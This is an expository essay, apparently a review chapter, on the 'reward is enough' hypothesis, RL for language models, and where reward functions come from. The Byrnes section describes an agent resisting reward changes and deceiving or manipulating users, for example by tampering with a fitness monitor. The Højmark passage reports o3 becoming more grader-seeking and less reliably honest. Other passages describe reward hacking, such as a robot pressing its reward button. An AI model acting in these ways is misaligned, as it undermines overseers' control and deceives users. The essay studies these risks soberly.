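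This counts against the suggestion in "Reward is enough" that reinforcement learning agents "may be the only feasible solutions" in environments as complex as the natural world. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that reward is enough, because there can be more than one way to become intelligent. A defender can reply that the text exists only because people spent thousands of years learning from their own rewards. That reasonably explains where the knowledge came from, but a defender who says this accepts that the machine could acquire much of it without earning any rewards itself.

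The success of language models also supports part of the argument for reward. Silver and colleagues argued that a simple objective can produce many abilities if the environment is rich enough. Predicting the next token is a simple objective, and human text proved rich enough for it to produce many abilities. Following a proof helps a model predict the last line, and knowing what a character wants helps it predict what she will say. The argument held for prediction before anyone had shown that it holds for reward on a similar scale.

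Silver and colleagues had considered prediction and learning from human data as alternatives to reward, and their judgements have fared unevenly.

"Reward is enough" doubts that language modelling alone can produce the full range of linguistic abilities, and this doubt has held up in part. Models trained only to predict text have learned far more than grammar and summarizing, but they often continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so developers train them further before releasing them as chatbots.

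"Reward is enough" also argues that prediction gives no principle for choosing actions, and so can't by itself be enough for intelligence that pursues goals. This is logically correct, but it was less of an obstacle in practice than it seemed. Human text contains many examples of people choosing actions for good reasons, so a user can ask a model trained to predict that text what an expert would do next, and then do it.

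"Reward is enough" also suggests that offline learning, or learning from a fixed set of recorded data, can solve only problems that the data already largely solves. This claim is harder to judge. The paper's example is that recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. But human text contains a great deal about designing machines, so the example works only for narrow data. "Largely" is also hard to measure, because a contest problem may be new even though thousands of textbook solutions use the techniques it requires.

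The judgement that has held up best is that a system trained to imitate people may be limited to what people already do. Developers of language models came to share this worry and added reinforcement learning partly because of it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argued that human examples of reasoning limit a model's performance and keep it from finding better methods. They produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base on problems with known answers, without first training it on worked examples. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. The training did not otherwise constrain how it reasoned.

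For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The training method compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and only correctness counts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the others. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It has to succeed by chance before it can improve, like the player looking for Montezuma's key.

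During training, the model's answers became longer and more often included checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches. The largest gain was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The scores below, in per cent, come from the DeepSeek-R1 paper and its supplement.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 15.6 | 77.9 |
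| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| IF-Eval (following detailed instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 |

The model's AIME score rose to 86.7 per cent when it answered each problem several times and the most common answer counted. The gain in mathematics is very large for such a simple reward. Outside mathematics, the changes were smaller, and the model became worse at following instructions. It also mixed Chinese and English in the same answer. DeepSeek fixed many of these faults in its final model, R1, by using human-like examples and further rounds of training on both examples and reward.

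So one simple reward greatly improved one family of abilities. But the model already had broad knowledge before the reward, which makes this weaker evidence for the conjecture than it first appears.

### Why the scores do not isolate reward

Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. The base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and computer code, including worked reasoning. DeepSeek didn't deliberately add text from other AI models, but some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the supplement, this training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

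To check whether earlier reasoning models were responsible, the DeepSeek team also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, the new version scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on the 2025 contest. A version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9 and 4.6 per cent. These results make it unlikely that the model was only recovering reasoning copied from other reasoning models, but it was still influenced by human mathematics, on which it had already been trained intensively.

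In early experiments with two other models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The team concluded that the method needs larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B was as small as one of the models that failed. What a model has learned beforehand probably matters too.

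The team also tried a method inspired by AlphaZero, in which the model searched through possible next steps in its reasoning. The method ran into problems because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and because it was hard to train a value function to judge unfinished reasoning. This indicates how much AlphaZero's success depended on the properties of board games.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded another mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of that gain must have come from habits the model already had. Models from other families gained much less from random rewards, or nothing. Comparing scores before and after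 training therefore can't show how much a model learned from its reward unless researchers also repeat the training with an uninformative reward.

### Did the base model already have the ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

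Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get at each problem. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on a test each time it tries. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 per cent and the base model about 5 per cent. With 18 attempts, the two are about level, and with 100, the base model solves more than 99 per cent of the problems at least once.

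Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures when they compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems a model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

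A model with that many attempts might get a numerical answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. A program is also unlikely to be right by luck, because it has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce any solution, but the base models needed only hundreds of attempts, or at most a few thousand.

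They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, though they checked only two problems. Adjusting the trained models to give more varied answers didn't close the gap, and six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The DeepSeek team found a similar advantage for distillation when it compared two models of 32 billion parameters. The one trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, while the one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0.

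Whether reinforcement learning adds ability depends on what counts as an ability. An engineer who needs a correct calculation usually can't test 256 answers to find the right one. For her, a model that is right on the first attempt is better at achieving goals, even if the base model would have found the same answer eventually. By McCarthy's definition, the training can therefore make a model more intelligent without teaching it any new reasoning steps.

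The result is more damaging to the conjecture about learning, which says that learners acquire the abilities their environment demands. AlphaZero clearly did, because an untrained AlphaZero wouldn't beat Stockfish even in a million games. But the models that Yue and colleagues studied mostly became more reliable at what they could already do.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time. They suggested that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

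Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested longer training in *ProRL*. They trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original model had been weakest. This is good evidence against a fixed limit, but the experiment didn't start from reward alone either, because the original model had already learned from human text and from R1's solutions.

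*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of unknown training data by using artificial reasoning problems, which let the researchers control everything the model sees. Reinforcement learning produced real gains, even with 128 attempts per problem, when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. The model could apply its skills in a new kind of setting only if it had seen at least a little of that setting in pretraining. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different training conditions.

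*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems. The order could matter because a model that starts with long problems may almost never get a reward. If it gets each step right half of the time, it will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If it first practises on short problems until it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will solve the 20-step problem in about 12 per cent of its attempts.

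By the standard of Yue and colleagues, this model has a new ability, because the base model would almost certainly fail all of a thousand attempts. But the base model could already do each step. So whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only strengthens them depends partly on how long a chain of familiar steps has to be before we call it new.

### Learning from experience instead of human data

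In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton predict that agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". They divide recent AI into three periods. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us* summarises these as an era of simulation that included programs such as AlphaGo, an era of human data that began with GPT-3, and an era of experience that began in 2024.

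"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof as its example of the new era. AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by writing proofs in a formal language and having a program check them. It didn't have to discover mathematics from nothing, because it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more.

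Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years, act in the world instead of only exchanging text, and plan with models of what their actions will cause. They also want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action and not from a person's opinion of it beforehand. An agent learns what an expert expects to be good if the expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, but it can learn that an odd recipe works if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Crop yields, profits or energy use could also serve as grounded rewards.

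This is a sensible answer to the worry about imitating people, because an agent that needs experts to approve its every idea can't get far beyond them. But it is hard to apply widely. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that mathematics and programming suit this training because their answers can be checked, while people's preferences about text are subjective. The DeepSeek team had no reliable reward for creative writing, so it used human-like examples. The consequences of a medical treatment or a school curriculum can also take years to appear, so an agent might get only a few useful rewards in a decade.

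Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI may well consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he doesn't think grounded rewards and human feedback would keep them safe. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could lead to a change in an agent's reward before, for example, it uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate this and have a reason to stop anyone from changing its reward. If that reward depends on people seeming satisfied, the agent would also have a reason to deceive or pressure them.

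An agent meant to help a user get fitter could tamper with her heart-rate monitor and then manipulate her into reporting that she is satisfied. The objection doesn't count against the conjecture about learning. If anything, it is more serious if the conjecture is true, because better learners will find more unintended ways to get reward.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Both authors now lead companies that plan to build such learners. On 13 July 2026, Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the announcement, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, as reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

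The founders hope to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they justify continual learning with the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it. AlphaZero's situation was nearly the opposite. Sutton also gives language models more credit than he did in his interview with Patel, saying they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

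The lab shares its name with OaK, a design that Sutton presented in 2025. The letters stand for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door until one reaches it. The design repeats a cycle:

1. The agent learns which features of its situation are useful, such as being near the charger.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about such a feature without giving up too much of its main reward.
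3. It learns an option that does this.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with these options instead of with single movements, and builds further features from what it has learned.

This way, a can-collecting robot could plan to "go to the charger, then search the kitchen" without considering each turn of its wheels. The agent would invent all these smaller tasks itself while pursuing one main reward, so a working OaK agent would be close to what the 2021 conjecture describes. But OaK is still an incomplete plan. Sutton has said it needs neural networks that can learn continually, and current networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn. He calls this problem "totally curable". The design also needs a good way to invent features.

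Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", although many researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still expect substantial progress from language models.

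Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the main model for Silver's project, which aims to discover general knowledge without large collections of human data. Three of his company's six recently named cofounders worked with him on AlphaStar, which had to start from human games. The company is aiming for much more than AlphaStar did, with less human help. Its funding shows that investors find the aim plausible, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

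### An experiment that could separate reward from human data

Researchers could separate the effects of text and reward by training copies of the same learner with the same amount of computing in the same simulated world, such as the pebble collector's coast, and varying only what each copy learns from.

| Learner | Human text beforehand | Reward during its life |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | For each pebble it collects |
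| Scrambled reward | No | Just as often, but at random moments |
| Text only | Yes | At random moments |
| Text and reward | Yes | For each pebble it collects |

The learners with scrambled rewards are needed because a learner can also learn a lot by predicting what it will see next. They have the same chance to learn this way, but their rewards carry no information about pebbles. *Spurious Rewards* shows why the learner with text needs the same comparison.

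The researchers would choose tests of memory, planning and communication before training begins. The tests would involve no pebbles, and every learner would get the same short practice on them. If the reward-only learner did much better than the one with scrambled rewards, that would be strong evidence that one simple reward had produced general abilities. If only the learners with text did well, and the pebble reward improved them further, reward would be a useful addition to human data, at least for learners of that size.

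The simulation would also have to exclude human knowledge. If the other inhabitants of the coast were language models, the reward-only learner could acquire human language by talking to them, and would then be learning indirectly from the human text they were trained on. So those inhabitants would have to learn from scratch too.

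## Where reward functions come from

The learners in that experiment would get their pebble reward from the researchers, as AlphaZero got its reward from the rules of chess. Silver and colleagues also take the reward as given. But nobody writes a reward function for a squirrel, and an engineer who writes one for a robot may get it wrong.

A designer's goal, the reward an agent receives and the goal the trained agent pursues can all differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a video game, in which the designers wanted an agent to seek out a coin and rewarded it for collecting one. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In animals, evolutionary fitness takes the place of the designer's goal.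 A squirrel's brain presumably treats food as rewarding because squirrels with such brains left more offspring, but the squirrel knows nothing about fitness.

### What a trained agent pursues

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that want reward. He mainly considers methods that use the reward to adjust a network directly, making actions that earned more reward more likely. Suppose the can-collecting robot learns this way, and its operator presses a reward button whenever it puts a can in the bin. The argument then has four steps:

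1. The reward only changes the robot's network, by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations are about cans, bins and arm movements. The robot has no concept of reward yet, so there are no thoughts about reward to strengthen.
3. The robot therefore comes to pursue something like cans in the bin.
4. If it later learns what the button does, it will judge the plan of pressing it by the aims it already has. Pressing the button puts no cans in the bin, and would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting cans, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

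Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The robot doesn't meet this condition, however much reward it gets.

Some theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they show that certain learning algorithms end up with a policy that maximises reward. He answers that these theorems assume the agent explores everything, which no sensible agent in the real world does. If they applied to people, anyone whose brain would find a drug extremely rewarding would be bound to become an addict. He adds that evolution selected people for fitness without making them want it, so selecting agents for reward needn't make them want reward.

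*When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports an objection from the writer gwern that the argument covers too few algorithms, since a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The clearest case is AIXI, which is designed to plan for reward, and Turner accepts this. A robot that plans with a learned model of its rewards does something similar on a smaller scale, so it will press the button if its model predicts a large reward for doing so.

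The step about early training is also weak for language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. Turner conceded this in December 2025 and said he now considered direct pursuit of reward more likely, although he still didn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether language models follow what they believe earns reward. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader that scores the model's answers rewards a certain programming style, f, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

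grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the other authority wants f)

A model that always sided with the grader would score 1 − 0 = 1, one that always sided with the other authority would score −1, and one that ignored both would score 0. Højmark and colleagues applied this measure to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The score tended to be higher in later versions. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the score stayed near zero.

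The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the model believed the grader rewarded.

This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about reward, which Turner's argument gave little reason to expect. It doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake, because the measure also counts a model that pleases the grader for some other reason, such as to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward.

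The reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't depend on who is right here, since an agent can acquire memory and planning because they bring reward, whether or not it ever aims at reward. But the dispute matters for McCarthy's definition, because if the robot's goal is to get cans into the bin, we can't measure its intelligence just by adding up its rewards. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) makes a related distinction between the measure of success used in feedback to change an agent and the states the agent steers towards. Feedback and steering both continue in people, who keep learning, but only steering continues in a system that stops learning after training.

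### The optimal reward problem

If rewards are a way of shaping an agent, the best reward to give it may differ from what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a precise problem. Satinder Singh later became one of the authors of "Reward is enough". The problem starts from a particular agent A, with its own learning method and limitations, a set of reward functions it could use, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F, which gives a score to the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

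r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when A learns from r over its lifetime in a randomly drawn environment, and E is the average over environments and chance events. This is the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's (2011) dissertation.

One candidate for r rewards the agent for each gain in fitness, for example with a reward of 1 for each child. Since this candidate is always in the set, the optimal reward can't give lower expected fitness than this one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that whenever some other reward does better, evolution will favour rewards for things that are not themselves fitness.

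### Rewards for drinking and for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. The agent kept a table of the return it expected from each action in each state and updated the table after every step. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It learned only from its reward, while the researchers recorded its fitness separately.

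In the hungry-thirsty experiment, there was food in one corner and water in another. The corners were different in each life but stayed the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps. Eating satisfied the agent for one step, which raised its fitness by 1. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10 per cent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

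| The agent is | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| not hungry but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions produced fitter agents than any that depended on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, and the best size was 0.04, the difference between the first two rewards in the table. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

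A perfect learner wouldn't need this penalty, because it would work out that drinking makes later meals possible. But this agent had to discover this by trial and error, with a walk from one corner to another between drinking and eating. The penalty gave it a reason to drink straight away. The reward function didn't specify where the water was, so the agent had to learn that anew in each life.

The boxes experiment produced something like play. Two boxes stood in different corners, and a closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

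In one version of this experiment, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did during those steps could raise its fitness. The best reward function still encouraged it to open boxes. A hungry agent received −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. The agent therefore learned to reach and open the boxes before they held any food, and it began eating at almost its full rate when the food appeared. Agents with the best reward function based only on fitness still had to learn that the boxes contained food.

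The agents with the best reward ended up running back and forth between the boxes and eating from both, while those rewarded only for fitness mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

These experiments show that a useful reward can differ greatly from the goal it serves. But the search only set the reward's numerical values. The researchers had already decided that the reward could depend on thirst or on the state of the boxes, and after experimenting with the boxes, they chose which values to try.

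### Why limited agents need different rewards

Suppose a robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, ten steps from a charger. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise. It has a perfect map but can plan only one step ahead. Until it is next to the charger, every move it considers brings a reward of 0, so it chooses at random.

A random walk takes n(n + 1) steps on average to get n squares away from a closed end. The robot therefore needs 9 × 10 = 90 steps to reach the square next to the charger, and then one more.

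If the robot gets an internal reward of 0.1 for each step nearer to the charger and −0.1 for each step away, moving forward is always the best choice, and the robot arrives in ten steps. The table shows the average number of steps for robots with different amounts of foresight, assuming they slightly discount later rewards.

| Steps the robot can plan ahead | Reward for the charger only | With the internal reward |
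|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that can plan ten steps ahead sees the charger from the start and gains nothing from the internal reward.

An internal reward that suits a limited agent can also make a better one fail. Suppose the designer forgets the penalty for moving away. The one-step robot still goes straight to the charger. But a robot with unlimited foresight and a γ of 0.99 does best by stepping forward and back forever, which is worth about 5.0, compared with about 1.9 for going to the charger and finishing the task. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

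Restoring the penalty solves this, because gains and losses then nearly cancel on any round trip. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) never changes which policies are best. Φ can be any function that gives a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the charger.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the effect of foresight on a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and searched for the internal reward that best achieved this for planners of different depths. The internal reward could include a bonus of

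1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago, and 0.99 for one it took a hundred steps ago.

The bonus made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, since it moved at random whatever its reward. It didn't help birds that planned eight or more steps ahead either, because they could always see how to reach the worm. It greatly helped birds in between, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead would have.

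Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent never benefits from an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal, because it already does as well as possible by pursuing that goal directly. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about people, which Singh and colleagues quote. They argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by caring only about descendants. People who lack that understanding benefit from also caring about food and sex.

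Some limitations last for the agent's whole life. In another version of the experiment, the bird could see a worm only when it reached it, and its model of the world couldn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked. These were the results for lives of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| For eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

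When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck because its faulty model predicted food where it had found food before. Even moving at random worked much better. The best reward gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, so it rewarded a long-neglected action more than eating. In a longer test, a bird with this reward ate about two-thirds as many worms as one that could keep track of the corridors.

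Singh and colleagues use this result to show the limits of bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. As an agent learns, such bonuses eventually stop affecting its behavior, but this bird needed a reason to keep exploring for its whole life.

Sorg and colleagues also tried an established problem in which a learner has to swing up a two-part arm until its tip is above a line, in as few steps as possible. Adding a reward for the height of the tip, much like the corridor robot's reward for getting nearer, improved learning in every case except one, where the learner's representation of the arm was too coarse for it to use the reward.

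### Hunger and curiosity

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated if it aims at a particular rewarding result, such as food, and intrinsically motivated if it is enjoyable or interesting in itself. The two don't differ in the source of the reward signal, because an animal's brain generates all its rewards, including those for food.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that everything an animal does ultimately serves bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. A need produces a drive, and reducing the drive is rewarding. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this into a reward function in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014):

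r = D(H) − D(H′)

The reward for an event is the resulting fall in drive, D(H) − D(H′). H is the state of the body before the event, H′ is its state afterwards, and the drive D grows with the distance from an ideal state. Suppose that only blood sugar matters and the drive is the square of its distance from the ideal level. The reward for a snack that raises blood sugar by one unit is then 16 − 9 = 7 for an animal four units short, 1 − 0 = 1 for an animal one unit short, and 0 − 1 = −1 for an animal already at the ideal level. The formula therefore explains why the same food is more rewarding to a hungry animal.

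Keramati and Gutkin also showed that with discounting, an animal that maximises these rewards keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state. Write D₀ for the present drive, D₁ for the drive after the next step, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by making its discounted future drives as small as possible.

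This explanation is incomplete, because animals also explore when doing so meets no bodily need. Singh and colleagues describe hungry rats that preferred exploring unfamiliar spaces to eating, rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Hull could reply that these animals had learned to associate exploration with food, but babies explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. A learned association also fades unless exploring keeps leading to food, while exploration stays attractive without any.

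Researchers have tried several formulas for curiosity. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an agent for events it predicts badly. If x is what the agent predicts and y is what it observes, the reward can be

r = (x − y)²

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors draws it to whatever it doesn't yet understand, and the reward disappears as its predictions improve. But some things never become predictable. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random and the reward is the squared error. The best the agent can do is predict 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.25 every time. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent learned to find the way out much more slowly.

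A better idea is to reward an agent for learning progress, meaning the fall in its average error:

r = (average error a while ago) − (average error now)

The random screen now gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A puzzle on which the average error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10 gives 0.15, and one the agent has already mastered gives nothing. But over a few trials, a lucky drop in error can look like progress, and a subject that takes a long time to understand may give no reward at first, so the agent may abandon it too early.

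Different agents benefit from different kinds of curiosity. Sorg and colleagues placed a bird in a world with a dark room covering two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart, so its model of the room was always wrong. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept going in and out on the same side. The best internal reward included a penalty for prediction error, the opposite of Schmidhuber's suggestion, and a bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. With this reward, the bird learned to walk around the room and ate more than six times as many worms. The penalty helped because the bird could never have learned to model the room correctly.

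Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Sex is more closely connected to leaving offspring than childhood play is, but evolution could have made both rewarding because both contribute to it. This explains where curiosity might come from, but not what a reward function would be in a human brain. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks whether a reward function corresponds to anything in us. Active inference, a separate theory, explains curiosity without rewards.

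### Learned and machine-written rewards

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying almost every candidate, which is practical only for very small problems. Others soon looked for faster methods. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved reward functions by varying and selecting short programs. It suggested that such a search might be especially useful when agents face a variety of environments, when the environment changes, or when their lives are short. Barto (2010) instead started from a random reward function and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that increased the agent's fitness.

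Zheng, Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, applied this kind of adjustment to neural networks in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their reward function was a network that could take into account the agent's whole life so far. In one task, an agent had many attempts to find an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place for one life but moved before the next. The learned reward first led the agent to rooms it hadn't checked and later back to the goal. When the researchers changed what the agent's actions did, a copied policy would have failed, but the reward function still worked because it rewarded results and left the agent to work out how to achieve them.

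In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as computer code. They gave it the program code of a simulated environment and a description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, and the system trained a robot with each one and reported the results to GPT-4, which then wrote improved versions. These rewards did better than ones written by human experts on 83 per cent of the 29 tasks tested. This comes very close to solving the optimal reward problem automatically, but people still had to supply the fitness function, which measures success on each task.

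Language models also help write rewards for other language models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used one to write a checklist for each question in subjects such as medicine, where a simple test of correctness is often impossible. Another model then compared answers with the checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of items that an answer satisfied. This extends reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming, although the reward still depends on a judgment of the answer rather than on its consequences. The 2026 results of Højmark and colleagues suggest a further danger, that a model trained this way might learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will favor.

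### Does reward design just move the intelligence elsewhere?

If a reward works only because somebody clever designed it, the reward may contain much of the intelligence it is supposed to explain. *The Reward Problem* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, who wrote in 2007 that designing a reward takes "a lot of trial and error". Go was unusually easy because a standard set of rules gives a computable score for any finished game. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote the reward functions, drawing on knowledge from an enormous amount of human text.

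Searching for a reward function can also take many more steps than the learning that follows. In the boxes experiment, running each of the 54,000 reward functions for a single life of 10,000 steps would take 540 million steps, while the agent that used the resulting reward function needed only 10,000.

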